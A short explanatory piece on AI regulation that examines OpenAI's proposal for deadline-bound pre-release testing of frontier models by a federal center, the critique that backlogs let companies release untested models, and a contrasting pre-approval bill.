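Congress could set a deadline to keep a slow regulator from holding up releases. Under OpenAI's proposal, the most capable models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, before public release. The requirement would take effect once the center had enough staff and expertise. If the center missed its deadline for a model, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the system "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Even a completed evaluation couldn't block a release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

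Suppose the center can test two models at a time, and each test takes 60 days, which is also the deadline. If five companies submit models in the same week, three can release their models without a completed test. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny would have a reason to submit its model when the center is busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. With another 60 days, the center could finish two more tests, leaving one model untested.

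The pause bill instead requires approval before deployment, so a developer might have to wait as long as the regulator took to decide. An understaffed regulator would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones, but no company could release a model sooner by submitting it at a busy time.
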